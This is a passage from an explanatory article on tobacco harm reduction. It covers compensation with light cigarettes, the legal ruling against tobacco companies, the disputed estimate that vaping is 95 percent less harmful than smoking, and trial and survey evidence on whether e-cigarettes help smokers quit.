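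Russell proposed a cigarette with less tar and normal nicotine to avoid compensation, since smokers would have no reason to puff harder. His plan depended on the ratio of tar to nicotine, but Monograph 13 shows that this ratio changes with how a person smokes. When researchers set a machine to puff hard on ultra-light cigarettes, the ratio rose to about that of light cigarettes under the standard test. A brand with a low ratio on the standard test could therefore have a higher one when people smoked it.

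### What officials advised and what happened to lung cancer

American health authorities endorsed lower-tar cigarettes in the 1960s, and British officials also urged smokers to switch. Australian health authorities published machine readings from 1967, and packets carried them until 2006, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*. The advice was sincere, and for a while the evidence supported it. Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes than among other smokers.

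National death rates did not support this. As low-tar brands took over the American market, lung cancer deaths kept rising. They peaked among white men only in 1990 and were still rising among women when Monograph 13 appeared. The American Cancer Society ran two very large studies more than twenty years apart. Smokers in the later study used cigarettes with much lower tar readings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked and for how long.

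The early studies probably went wrong because of who chose low-tar brands. Many of these smokers were worried about their health and may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. Researchers who recorded the brand at the start and did not check again could credit the cigarette with a benefit that came from quitting.

In 1999 Donna Shalala, then US health secretary, asked for a review of the evidence, according to a question-and-answer page on the National Cancer Institute's *Monograph 13*. The reviewers concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health, and that the marketing of low-tar brands may have encouraged people to start smoking and discouraged them from quitting. They also said that anyone who claims in future that a product reduces harm must prove it by measuring both the dose that users receive and the actual biological effect.

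### The 2006 fraud ruling

The companies understood compensation long before most officials did. A Philip Morris memo discussed it in 1961. In 1975 the company's tests found that people who usually smoked regular Marlboros took in as much smoke from Marlboro Lights. Staff at British American Tobacco asked in 1977, "should we 'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables?" The league tables were official rankings of brands by their machine readings. Engineers also worked on what they called elastic cigarettes, which gave a low reading on the machine but a much higher dose to a smoker who wanted one.

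The US government sued the main tobacco companies under a civil racketeering law, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them on 17 August 2006. She wrote that the companies had "distorted the truth about low-tar and light cigarettes" to keep people from quitting, as CNN Money (2006) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that the judge barred the companies from using words such as "light" and "mild" and ordered them to publish corrections. Philip Morris and its parent Altria said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling.

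An appeal court upheld the central finding, that the companies had knowingly spread false information about light cigarettes and intended to defraud smokers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The companies' corrections did not run in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, some forty years after smokers had switched to light cigarettes in the 1970s.

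Cigarettes still had vents after the labels were gone, because the ruling dealt with what companies said about their cigarettes. *Cigarette Design Features in Low-, Middle-, and High-Income Countries* tested brands from around the world and found vent holes in 82 percent of the filtered cigarettes from rich countries and 16 percent of those from poor ones.

### How far the comparison holds

Tim McAfee, who used to run the US government's office on smoking and health, thinks e-cigarettes are repeating the history of light cigarettes. He told NPR that every product the industry had promoted as safer over a century turned out to be "an unutterable scam". K. Michael Cummings replied that a product can help smokers even if tobacco companies back it.

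Light cigarettes are a poor physical comparison for e-cigarettes. A light cigarette burned tobacco and diluted the smoke with air, and smokers undid the dilution. An e-cigarette burns nothing, so a vaper who puffs harder to get more nicotine will inhale more vapour, including any harmful chemicals it contains, but no tar.

Supporters of switching also point out that researchers no longer have to rely on smoking machines. Tests of blood and saliva showed that light cigarettes did not reduce smokers' exposure as the machine readings had suggested. The same kind of test shows far lower levels of several cancer-causing chemicals in people who have switched completely to vapes than in people who smoke, and the results already reflect how hard someone puffs. Some of the people who know the light-cigarette evidence best find this convincing. Kenneth Warner, who helped review Monograph 13 before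 publication, later became one of the fifteen past presidents who argued for a more favourable view of vaping.

The abstinence camp replies that lower exposure to toxic chemicals does not prove a lower risk of disease. Monograph 13 asked for evidence on both, and vaping has not been common for long enough to show its effect on diseases that take decades to develop. Tests for chemicals in the body also detect only those that researchers look for. They could miss a flavouring that is safe to eat but damages the lungs after twenty years of inhalation. Smokers who choose vapes may also differ from those who don't, a problem that affected the early studies of filtered cigarettes. These are good reasons to doubt any precise figure for the risk of vaping, but weaker reasons to think that vaping is as dangerous as smoking, because vapers take in much less of the known poisons.

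The comparison with light cigarettes works best as a warning that e-cigarettes could keep people from quitting. Light cigarettes did much of their damage by reassuring smokers who might otherwise have stopped. E-cigarettes could do the same, even if their vapour were fairly harmless, to a smoker who vapes to get through the working day and keeps smoking in the evening. Tests on people who have switched completely don't apply to that smoker. Tobacco companies also still have a reason to encourage this pattern, since they still sell cigarettes and, according to TobaccoTactics, still depend on them for growth.

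WHO has proposed limiting the nicotine in vaping liquid, which may make vapes less addictive for teenagers. But if vapers compensate as smokers of light cigarettes did, those used to a stronger liquid will puff more to get their usual dose and inhale more of everything else in the vapour.

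## How much less harmful than smoking: the 95 percent estimate

Supporters of switching often say that vaping is 95 percent less harmful than smoking. The figure goes back to a two-day workshop in London in July 2013, where a panel of experts scored nicotine products by how much harm they judged each one to do. It did not come from tracking vapers' health over decades. Critics have attacked the panel ever since, but researchers have also gathered evidence that does not depend on it.

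### How the panel reached its number

The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which the British pharmacologist David Nutt had founded three years earlier, chose a panel of experts in pharmacology, toxicology, medicine and law. The panel included David Balfour, later one of the fifteen past presidents who argued for a more favourable view of vaping. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes how the panel used multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for adding up harms that have no common unit, such as a death from lung cancer and a lost job.

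The panel compared twelve products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, on fourteen kinds of harm. Seven were harms to the user, including illness, death, dependence and the loss of relationships. The other seven were harms to other people, including injury from second-hand smoke, crime and the cost to the economy. For each harm, the panel gave the worst product 100 points and scored the rest in proportion, so 50 points meant half as much harm as the worst product and zero meant none.

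The harms do not all matter equally, so the panel also weighted them. For each one, members asked how big the gap was between the most and the least harmful product, and how much they cared about that gap. They ranked economic cost first among the harms to others and judged it 70 percent as important as the leading harm to users. A computer program then scaled the fourteen weights to add up to 100, with 67 for harms to users and 33 for harms to others.

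A product's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of that harm, divided by 100:

total = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₁₄ × s₁₄) ÷ 100

Here w₁ is the weight of the first harm, s₁ is the product's score on it, and so on. Suppose there were only three harms, with these invented weights and scores:

| Harm | Weight | Cigarette's score | Vape's score | Vape's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
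| Death from disease | 50 | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Dependence | 20 | 100 | 40 | 8.0 |
| Economic cost | 30 | 100 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 100 | | | 9.3 |

The cigarette's total is 100, so this imaginary vape does 9.3 percent as much harm. If its score for death should have been 20 instead of 2, its total nearly doubles, to 18.3. If the panel instead doubles the weight of dependence and reduces the other two weights to compensate, the total rises to about 17. The first change corrects a factual error, while the second reflects a different view of how bad addiction is, which the two camps disagree about.

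In the real exercise, cigarettes scored 99.6 and e-cigarettes 4. Small cigars came second at 67, followed by pipes at 22. Snus scored 5 and licensed nicotine medicines about 2.

Five harms accounted for 92.7 of the 99.6 points the panel gave cigarettes: illness, death and dependence among users, and economic cost and injury among everyone else. Cigarettes had the maximum score on all five, so those harms carried nearly 93 percent of the weight. To give e-cigarettes a total of only 4 points, the panel had to score them very low on long-term illness and death, but in 2013 it had hardly any direct evidence on either. It even rated them slightly less harmful than snus, which researchers had been studying for decades.

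The total also depends partly on how many people use a product, because the panel considered worldwide use when it scored harm to others. Small cigars matched cigarettes on the main harms to users and had a lower total mostly because fewer people smoke them. A total of 4 is therefore not quite an estimate of the risk to one vaper. Nutt and his co-authors later explained that the 95 percent figure came from the scores for harm to users alone, which is roughly consistent with the scores themselves. Cigarettes could get at most 67 points for harm to users, and almost all of the e-cigarette's 4 points were in that category. Dividing 4 by 67 gives about 6 percent, and the unrounded scores could bring that closer to 5.

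### From the workshop to official advice

On 19 August 2015, Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, published a review of the evidence on e-cigarettes by Ann McNeill, Peter Hajek and colleagues. The agency's press release, *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*, called the figure "the current best estimate". Hajek went further and said that smokers who switch "remove almost all the risks" smoking poses to their health.

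The review itself said only that the earlier estimate still appeared reasonable. It cited the Nutt paper and a briefing for a group of members of parliament, both of which put the harm of vaping at around a twentieth of smoking's. In *The dirty dozen twelve myths about e-cigarettes* (2019), Simon Chapman, an Australian tobacco researcher and long-standing critic of e-cigarettes, complains that the agency never explained how the number was calculated. He is right that a reader could not have reconstructed it from the review.

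The Royal College of Physicians' *Nicotine without smoke* (2016) states that the long-term risks of vaping are "unlikely to exceed 5%" of those of smoking and may well be substantially lower. This is a bolder claim than "around 95 percent less" because it treats 5 percent as a likely upper limit, not a best guess. The College still expected years of inhaling even low levels of particles and carcinogens to carry some risk, particularly of lung cancer and chronic lung disease, and it called for product standards to reduce that risk.

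The agency relied on the panel and the College cited both, so the three did not reach the same answer independently, although people sometimes cite them as if they had. The College also reviewed the chemistry at length. It noted that e-cigarette vapour contains far fewer toxicants than smoke, mostly at much lower levels, and that these levels are probably below workplace exposure limits. That is a sound reason to expect much less harm, but it is harder to see how the chemistry alone produces a ceiling of 5 percent rather than, say, 2 or 15.

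### The objections and the replies

*The Lancet* attacked the review in an editorial nine days after it came out, judging by the dates in O'Dowd (2015), *Leading journal questions Public Health England's stance on e-cigarettes*. The journal called the basis of the 95 percent figure "extraordinarily flimsy". It pointed out that Nutt and colleagues had admitted a "lack of hard evidence" for most of their scores and had used no formal criterion to recruit the experts. Public Health England had not passed on either warning.

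The editorial also raised possible financial conflicts of interest. Euroswiss Health had funded the workshop, with support from an Italian anti-smoking league. Riccardo Polosa, a member of the panel, was the league's chief scientific adviser and had worked as a consultant for an e-cigarette distributor. The journal that published the Nutt paper had added a note about another member, Karl Fagerström, who had connections with an e-cigarette company associated with British American Tobacco. The journal's editors decided to publish the paper anyway because the company made products to help people stop smoking.

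Nutt, Phillips and colleagues replied in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (2016) that Euroswiss Health had told them it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies, and that no sponsor had influenced the scores. They also defended the experts' qualifications. *The Lancet* had overreached in describing the panel as having "no prespecified expertise in tobacco control", since several members had spent much of their careers on nicotine and smoking.

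Their answer on bias is less convincing. They wrote that an impartial facilitator had made members justify their scores in front of the others, so that no one biased member could have much effect on the result. But a facilitator can't supply views that no member holds. If most of the panel was already inclined to favour e-cigarettes, careful discussion would have produced consistently favourable scores.

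They also argued that people had bought millions of e-cigarettes since 2006 with little sign of serious harm, and that this was itself evidence. It is evidence against harms that would appear within a few years, such as frequent poisonings or sudden lung damage. It is very weak evidence about lung cancer, because there was no lung cancer epidemic seven years after cigarettes became popular either.

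Public Health England answered its critics in a blog post in September 2015, this time relying more on chemistry than on the panel. It said that most of the harmful chemicals in smoke are absent from vapour, and that those that remain are mostly below 5 percent of their level in smoke, often at a hundredth or a thousandth of it. It also conceded, as its headline had not, that even if vaping carried 5 percent of the risk of smoking, a smoker would gain a great deal by switching, but someone who had never smoked would be taking on a substantial new risk.

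Five years later Thomas Eissenberg, a tobacco researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, and several co-authors called the estimate a "factoid" and argued that it was out of date, even if it had once been reasonable. The university's release, *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid*, reports their reasons: devices and liquids had changed since 2013, evidence of possible harm had built up, many more people vaped, and studies had linked vaping with later smoking.

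The point about devices is strong. In early tests that the Royal College describes, two first-generation e-cigarettes gave new users very little nicotine or none that could be detected in their blood. Later models have bigger batteries and can sustain nicotine levels close to a smoker's. The panel therefore scored a product that hardly anyone uses now, but this doesn't show whether the risk has risen or fallen. More power can mean more formaldehyde, but users may also need fewer puffs from a device that delivers nicotine efficiently, and it is more likely to replace cigarettes completely. The last two reasons, about how many people vape and whether they go on to smoke, matter a great deal for public policy but don't affect how dangerous vaping is for a smoker who switches.

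GSTHR quotes the agency's 2020 report as saying that "at least 95% less harmful" was still a good way to communicate the difference. Changing "around" to "at least" made the claim stronger, but calling the figure a good way to communicate the difference was a more modest defence than calling it a best estimate.

### What vapers take in

Researchers can test what is in a vaper's body directly, without relying on the panel's opinion, using the kind of test that discredited light cigarettes. One of the most useful measures is NNAL, which the body makes from a cancer-causing chemical specific to tobacco. The amount in the body takes 10 to 18 days to halve, so researchers have to wait some weeks after a smoker switches before they measure it.

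In 2017, Lion Shahab and colleagues published a comparison of 181 British smokers and ex-smokers. Some only smoked, some smoked and also used either vapes or nicotine replacement therapy, and some had quit smoking and had long used only one of those two products. All groups took in roughly the same amount of nicotine. Those who only vaped had about 97 percent less NNAL than those who only smoked, and much less of several other toxicants. Those who both vaped and smoked had levels close to those of people who only smoked.

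The Royal College cites a more hopeful result for people who do both. In a study of smokers who took up vaping, levels of acrolein, a lung irritant in smoke, fell both in those who switched completely and in those who kept smoking some cigarettes. The two findings are compatible because study volunteers who have just received a vape tend to cut down, while many people who have settled into using both may smoke almost as much as before. How much a dual user's exposure falls depends on how many cigarettes the vape replaces.

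McNeill led another review for the English government in 2022, which ran to 1,468 pages, according to ASH's *OHID Vaping evidence review findings*. King's College London's *Vaping substantially less harmful than smoking, largest review of its kind finds* reports that the review's strongest evidence came from tests of exposure to toxicants. The review concluded that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking "in the short to medium term". This time limit matters because the diseases that kill most smokers develop over the long term.

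Several researchers have tried to estimate harm from chemical measurements, and their estimates differ widely. Stephens modelled the cancer risk of different aerosols by combining the amount of each carcinogen with published estimates of how dangerous it is to inhale. In this model, most e-cigarettes had less than 1 percent of the cancer potency of tobacco smoke. A small minority were much more potent, usually because too much power was going to the coil.

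Another team used biomarkers instead and estimated that vaping is 33 percent as harmful overall as smoking. The team took five studies that compared people who only vaped with people who only smoked, and assumed that a difference in toxicants would produce an equal difference in disease. Vapers had 28 percent of the smokers' levels for chemicals linked to lung disease, 35 percent for heart disease and 42 percent for cancer. The researchers regarded 33 percent as a likely upper limit, because smoke contains thousands of chemicals that they did not count and some supposed vapers may still have been smoking. By the same rough arithmetic as before, one smoker who switches would offset only two new vapers if the figure is 33 percent, compared with 19 if it is 5 percent.

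Both methods also assume that a tenth of the dose does about a tenth of the damage. This is reasonable for many carcinogens but not for heart disease. People who smoke one cigarette a day have roughly half the extra risk of heart disease of people who smoke twenty, despite inhaling only about a twentieth of the smoke. If some of the substances that remain in vapour affect the heart in the same way, a vaper's risk of heart disease could be well above 5 percent of a smoker's even if exposure is below 5 percent.

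Some substances are found at higher levels in vapour than in smoke. The Royal College mentioned one test that found six times as much copper in vapour, and another that found more nickel and silver, though it thought the amounts were too small to be a major concern. It was more worried about flavourings. Diacetyl, which gives popcorn its buttery taste, is safe to eat but can permanently scar the small airways of people who inhale a lot of it for a long time.

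### Evidence from disease

Large health surveys now include vapers, so researchers can also compare how often vapers and smokers are ill. Stanton Glantz and colleagues pooled many such comparisons in 2024. The odds of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the lung disease that includes emphysema, were 47 percent lower among vapers than among smokers. The odds of heart disease were 19 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. People who both vaped and smoked had higher odds of every disease in the analysis than people who only smoked.

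These results look worse for the 95 percent estimate than they should, because they compare total odds of illness, and non-smokers get ill too. The proper comparison is between the extra illness that each product causes. If smokers have four times a non-user's odds of the lung disease, vapers, at 47 percent lower, would have about 2.1 times the odds. The smoker's excess is then 3 and the vaper's 1.1, so vaping would appear to do 37 percent of the harm rather than 53 percent.

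That is still far above 5 percent, and the most likely reason is that most adult vapers used to smoke. Surveys that question people only once can't show whether the illness or the vaping came first. Researchers can adjust for past smoking, but people remember it imprecisely, and those who switch because they are ill differ from those who don't in ways that questionnaires don't capture. The same problem probably explains much of the result for dual users, who often take up vaping because they are heavy smokers or already unwell. In Shahab's comparison, their toxicant levels are no higher than other smokers', so it would be surprising if also vaping had made them so much sicker.

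Studying young people avoids part of this problem, because few of them have smoked for long. The British paediatricians' review of August 2026 linked vaping in children to breathing problems, which is a reason to take irritation of the airways seriously. But the review cannot be used to predict how often those children will have emphysema at sixty, or how they would compare with lifelong smokers.

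Researchers studying cancer risk mostly have to look for early biological changes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a study that found similarly raised levels of DNA damage in people who only vaped and people who smoked. Such damage can lead to cancer, but cells repair much of it, and nobody knows how many tumours a given amount will cause. The result is hard to reconcile with Stephens's estimate of less than 1 percent. It justifies more research on people who have never smoked, but it is too indirect to show that vapers and smokers face the same risk of cancer.

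### What it would take to measure lifetime risk

The evidence that smokers who switch completely to vaping take in far less of the major known poisons is among the strongest in this field, and it comes from different laboratories and different kinds of test. It is enough to justify telling a smoker that vaping is very likely to be much less dangerous than smoking, but not to put a specific percentage on the lifetime risk of disease. The 5 percent figure may be right, or it may be too high for cancer and too low for heart disease. A single number for every device and every disease is necessarily crude.

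Replacing the guess with a measurement would require a very large study lasting decades. Researchers would recruit smokers of similar age and smoking history who then keep smoking, switch completely to vaping or give up nicotine, along with people who have never smoked, some of whom vape. They would test everyone's blood and urine every year or two, record which devices people used, and check their names against cancer registers and death records. They could then compare switchers with people who gave up nicotine to estimate the harm vaping adds, and with continuing smokers to estimate the harm switching avoids. Comparing vapers and non-vapers who had never smoked would provide the clearest test of vaping's effects, since past cigarettes could not explain their illnesses.

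It would be unethical to assign non-smokers to vape at random, so the researchers would still have to account for differences between people who choose to vape and those who don't. People would also move between groups, and manufacturers would keep changing the devices. An answer on heart attacks could come fairly soon, because a smoker's risk starts to fall within a few years of quitting. An answer on lung disease will take longer. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes a review warning that the effects of vaping on a whole population "may not be apparent until the middle of this century".

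## Whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit

Smokers get most of the benefit of vaping only if they give up cigarettes, and for years researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether vaping helps them do that. In randomised trials, smokers who received vapes quit more often than those who received patches or gum, but in surveys, smokers who vaped were often no more likely to quit than other smokers, and were sometimes less likely to.

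Trials and surveys measure different things. In a trial, researchers assign vapes at random, so the groups start out alike and a later difference in quitting is probably due to the product. But the volunteers usually want to quit, and they often get counselling. In a survey, researchers follow people who decided for themselves whether to vape. Those who vape may do so to quit, to save money, or to get through a day in a no-smoking office. This is closer to how most people vape, but people who choose to vape differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their chances of quitting.

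### Two large trials

The best-known trial took place in English stop-smoking services, which offer free counselling and medication. Hajek, Phillips-Waller and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, randomly assigned 886 smokers to e-cigarettes or nicotine replacement. The nicotine replacement group typically chose a patch plus a faster-acting product such as a mouth spray, and could get supplies for up to three months. *Patterns of e-Cigarette Use and Smoking Cessation Outcomes* reports that the vaping group got a refillable device and enough liquid for about two weeks, then had to buy their own in whatever strength and flavour they liked. Both groups had weekly counselling for at least four weeks.

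A year later, 18.0 percent of the vaping group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9 percent of the nicotine replacement group. The researchers checked people's claims by measuring carbon monoxide in their breath, and counted anyone they could not reach as a smoker. Among those who had quit, about 80 percent of the vaping group were still vaping, while 9 percent of the other group were still using nicotine replacement.

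In the trial, 18 percent of the people given e-cigarettes met the standard for quitting smoking, and 80 percent of those quitters still vaped. The Hospitalist's *Long-term safety unclear* mistakenly gives the 80 percent as the share of everyone who received an e-cigarette. The share of the whole group who still vaped was 40 percent, according to AAFP's *Patient-Oriented Evidence That Matters*, a digest for American family doctors. Quitters who vaped made up about 14 percent of the group, so roughly a quarter of the group were vaping without having met the trial's standard for quitting. Many of them were presumably still smoking too.

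The trial may have somewhat overestimated the advantage of vapes. The volunteers knew which product they had, and a smoker who hoped for a vape and got patches may have tried less hard. About three quarters of them had also used nicotine replacement before, evidently without lasting success.

Reto Auer and colleagues published a larger trial, from Switzerland, in 2024. They recruited 1,246 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day and wanted to quit, and assigned 622 of them to vapes, according to *E-liquid flavors and nicotine concentration choices over 6 months*. Everyone got counselling. The vaping group also got two devices and free liquid for six months, and either group could buy nicotine replacement, according to *Adverse symptoms attributed to e-cigarettes over 6 months*. After six months, 28.9 percent of the vaping group had stayed off cigarettes since their quit date, compared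 with 16.3 percent of the control group. This is good evidence that adding free vapes to counselling helps, but nobody received free patches, so the trial can't show whether those would have done as well.

Quit rates also depend on how quitting is defined. When Auer and colleagues asked only about the past seven days, the rates rose to 59.6 and 38.5 percent. *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*, by Fillion and colleagues, reports that in a Canadian trial 23.6 percent of those given nicotine vapes had not smoked in the week before the one-year visit, compared with 9.9 percent of those given only counselling. But fewer than 4 percent of any group had stayed off cigarettes throughout. A seven-day measure counts people who quit after several lapses, as many smokers do, but also some who will soon start smoking again.

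### The pooled evidence

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combines these trials and updates its review as new ones appear. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* summarises the August 2026 edition, which covers 80 studies with 29,861 adults. Only 11 of the studies compared nicotine vapes with nicotine replacement therapy. *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation*, from the cannabis-medicine practice CED Clinic, gives the pooled ratios. A ratio of 1.61 means that 61 percent more people quit with nicotine vapes than with the alternative.

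| Nicotine vapes compared with | Trials | People | Pooled ratio | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement therapy | 11 | 4,114 | 1.61 | High |
| Vapes without nicotine | 7 | 1,918 | 1.34 | Moderate |
| Counselling alone or no help | 11 | 7,214 | 1.75 | Low |

Out of 100 people trying to quit, about 10 succeed with a nicotine vape and 6 with nicotine replacement. Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* also reports this gain of about four. The plausible range is one to seven extra quitters. The previous edition, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), put the ratio of quit rates at 1.55 and the gain at three, so the new trials changed little. The reviewers use "high certainty" to mean that they are very confident the true effect is close to their estimate, not that the effect is large. With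 either product, at least nine in ten people go on smoking.

Researchers can keep people from knowing which product they received only when comparing nicotine vapes with nicotine-free ones. In those trials, nicotine vapes still helped more people quit, so hope and novelty cannot explain all of their benefit.

The reviewers rated 41 of the 80 trials at high risk of bias. Tobacco or vaping companies had supported 8 of the 75 trials with disclosed funding. Excluding either group did not change the conclusions. Six reviewers, including Peter Hajek, had worked on trials in the review but did not assess their own.

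### What the surveys found

In 2016 Sara Kalkhoran and Stanton Glantz pooled 20 studies that compared smokers who vaped with smokers who did not. Most of the studies followed people who had chosen for themselves whether to vape. The vapers had 28 percent lower odds of quitting smoking.

Glantz defended the result in a post published by UCSF (2018), his university in San Francisco. He accepted that smokers who used powerful devices every day were more likely to quit than smokers who did not vape, but said that this group made up only 10 to 20 percent of vapers. He argued that the rest were less likely to quit than non-vapers, or no more likely, so vapers on average quit less.

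His next analysis, with Richard Wang and Sudha Bhadriraju, was less damning. In *E-cigs as consumer products don't help smokers quit*, Glantz (2020) emphasised that the analysis separated population studies from clinical trials. Across the population studies, smokers who vaped had about the same odds of quitting as those who didn't. Daily vapers had roughly 50 percent higher odds and occasional vapers roughly 50 percent lower. In the trials, vapes raised the quit rate by about 55 percent, almost exactly what Cochrane has found. Glantz agrees with Cochrane about the trials, but thinks the Food and Drug Administration should judge vapes by what happens when people buy them in shops.

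A recent American analysis supports him. Quach, Pierce and colleagues (2025), in *Daily or Nondaily Vaping and Smoking Cessation Among Smokers*, followed 6,013 people who smoked in 2017 and recorded who had quit for at least a year by 2021:

| Vaping in 2017 | Quit cigarettes | Quit both cigarettes and vapes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Some days | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Every day | 20.9% | 7.1% |

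Quach and colleagues matched each smoker who vaped with two similar smokers who didn't. They did this because daily vapers, who seem to do best at quitting cigarettes, were also more likely to have tried to quit in the past year and less likely to smoke every day, so many of them had good prospects anyway. The daily vapers' quit rate was 4.1 percentage points lower than that of their matches, which could be due to chance. The occasional vapers' rate was 5.3 points lower than that of their matches, which probably wasn't due to chance. The researchers concluded that vaping may prolong smoking.

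When the researchers combined all the vapers and matched them again, the gap shrank to 1.1 points. One would expect it to fall between the two groups' separate gaps of 4.1 and 5.3 points. The new matching probably picked different non-vapers, in which case the result depends a good deal on who is in the comparison group.

Karin Kasza and colleagues used the same national survey and got a more favourable result. In the survey's early years, smokers quit cigarettes at about the same rate whether or not they vaped. Between 2018 and 2021, about 31 percent of those who vaped quit, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't. Stronger devices had spread in the meantime. Many of the vapers in Quach and colleagues' study had given their first answers before those devices were common.

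### How the choice to vape can reverse a result

Suppose vapes help everyone who uses them. They raise a light smoker's chance of quitting from 20 to 24 percent, and a heavy smoker's from 5 to 8 percent. Suppose also that heavy smokers, who find it harder to quit, are more likely to try a vape:

| | Vapers | Vapers who quit | Non-vapers | Non-vapers who quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 100 | 24 | 400 | 80 |
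| Heavy smokers | 400 | 32 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 500 | 56 (11.2%) | 500 | 85 (17.0%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that vaping makes smokers about a third less likely to quit. Comparing heavy smokers with heavy smokers, and light with light, gives the right answer, but researchers can do this only for traits they have recorded. Selection can also make vapes look more effective than they are, as the American daily vapers show.

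A survey can also understate how much vaping helps if it begins after some vapers have already quit smoking. Suppose 1,000 smokers take up vaping and 200 of them quit smoking within a year. A survey of current smokers that begins then would include only the other 800, of whom 40 quit in the following year. Among 1,000 smokers who never vape, 100 quit in the first year and 90 of the remaining 900 in the second. The researchers would report quit rates of 5 percent for vapers and 10 percent for non-vapers, although 240 vapers and only 190 non-vapers quit over the two years.

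The British survey *Is the use of electronic cigarettes while smoking associated with smoking cessation* acknowledges that recruiting only smokers may have biased its sample towards "treatment failures". The American study also began with people who were still smoking.

Quach and colleagues answer that they matched people on many traits, including their interest in quitting, recent attempts, income and mental health. They also criticise a rival analysis of the same survey, in which people who vaped daily for a long period quit at twice the rate of others. Adjusting for differences between the groups barely changed that result, which they take as a sign that the adjustment was inadequate.

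This is a reasonable defence, but matching can also remove a real benefit. Quach and colleagues matched people on whether they smoked every day. If vaping had already helped someone cut down from daily to occasional smoking, the method would pair that person with an occasional smoker who didn't vape, and the comparison would not count the progress. The researchers say they assumed that few people had cut down for this reason, and that others should check. Until someone does, the surveys are weak evidence that vapes keep people smoking, though they are better evidence that smokers who vape only occasionally get little help from it.

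### Vapes without a clinic

Most people who buy a vape never see a counsellor, and many are not trying to quit. Glantz and Bareham add in their 2018 review of e-cigarette research that vapes may relieve the pressure to quit that smoke-free offices and restaurants create. A trial that recruits only people who want to quit can't detect this effect.

Both groups in the English trial received counselling, so counselling alone does not explain its result. The vapers also had to buy most of their own liquid. Other researchers have tested vapes with much less support. Pope and colleagues approached smokers in British hospital emergency departments, most of whom had come about something other than smoking, and gave half of them brief advice, a vape starter kit and a referral to a stop-smoking service. Six months later, 7.2 percent of that group had quit, compared with 4.1 percent of those who received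 only details of local services. Both rates are far below those in the English clinics, but the ratio between them is similar. Matthew Carpenter and colleagues sent American smokers about a month's supply of vapes with hardly any instructions, and these smokers were also more likely to stop than those who received nothing.

The evidence on smokers with no plans to quit comes from surveys. Kasza and colleagues reported in 2021 that 28 percent of such smokers who took up daily vaping later stopped smoking, compared with about 6 percent of those who did not vape. But few of the smokers took up daily vaping, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. According to *Predictors of cigarette discontinuation and reduction among adults never planning to quit*, a later analysis of the same survey, researchers can't tell from the data whether people began vaping before or after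 they stopped smoking.

Because smokers who choose to vape may differ from those who don't, researchers in England have studied the whole country over time. Emma Beard, Robert West and colleagues used monthly surveys from 2006 to 2017, which included about 50,000 smokers. As vaping spread, more attempts to quit succeeded, even after the researchers allowed for changes in cigarette prices, anti-smoking campaigns and tobacco laws. They estimated that vaping helped an extra 50,700 to 69,930 smokers quit in 2017, or about 1 percent of England's smokers. An earlier analysis by the same team found no clear change in how many people tried to quit.

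Something else that changed over the same years could have raised England's success rate, so the rise does not prove that vapes help smokers quit. But if vaping reduced smokers' odds of quitting by anything like 28 percent, the rate would probably have fallen as vapes became England's most popular quitting aid. English health officials also encouraged smokers to switch, so the effect may be smaller in countries where smokers hear that vapes are as bad as cigarettes. The US regulator has demanded evidence from manufacturers on whether flavoured vapes help more than tobacco-flavoured ones.

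### Whether quitting counts if the nicotine continues

People who accept this evidence can still disagree about whether vapes work, because they disagree about whether smokers should quit nicotine or only smoking. If success means giving up nicotine, the results of both large trials are reversed, with the vaping groups doing worse. In Switzerland, 33.7 percent of the control group were using no nicotine at six months, compared with 20.1 percent of the vaping group. In England, about 9 percent of the nicotine replacement group and under 4 percent of the vaping group had quit both smoking and the product they received.

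If success means avoiding disease, vapes look much better. For every 100 smokers in each group of the English trial, vapes produced 8.1 more quitters than nicotine replacement did, but 14.4 of the quitters in the vaping group were still vaping. Suppose those people vape for life, and vaping does a fraction *h* of the harm of smoking. If nicotine replacement is harmless, the advantage of vapes disappears only when the harm from continued vaping equals the gain from the extra quitters:

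14.4 × h = 8.1, so h ≈ 0.56

Vaping would have to be more than half as harmful as smoking to cancel the gain. Even the estimate from tests of toxicants in vapers' bodies, 33 percent, is well below that. The calculation leaves out any added harm to people who vape and keep smoking.

Advocates of abstinence can accept the figures and still object to switching smokers to e-cigarettes, because they consider addiction itself a harm. Supporters of switching reply that smokers come to a clinic because they fear cancer, and that a method that reduces the risk gives them the help they wanted.

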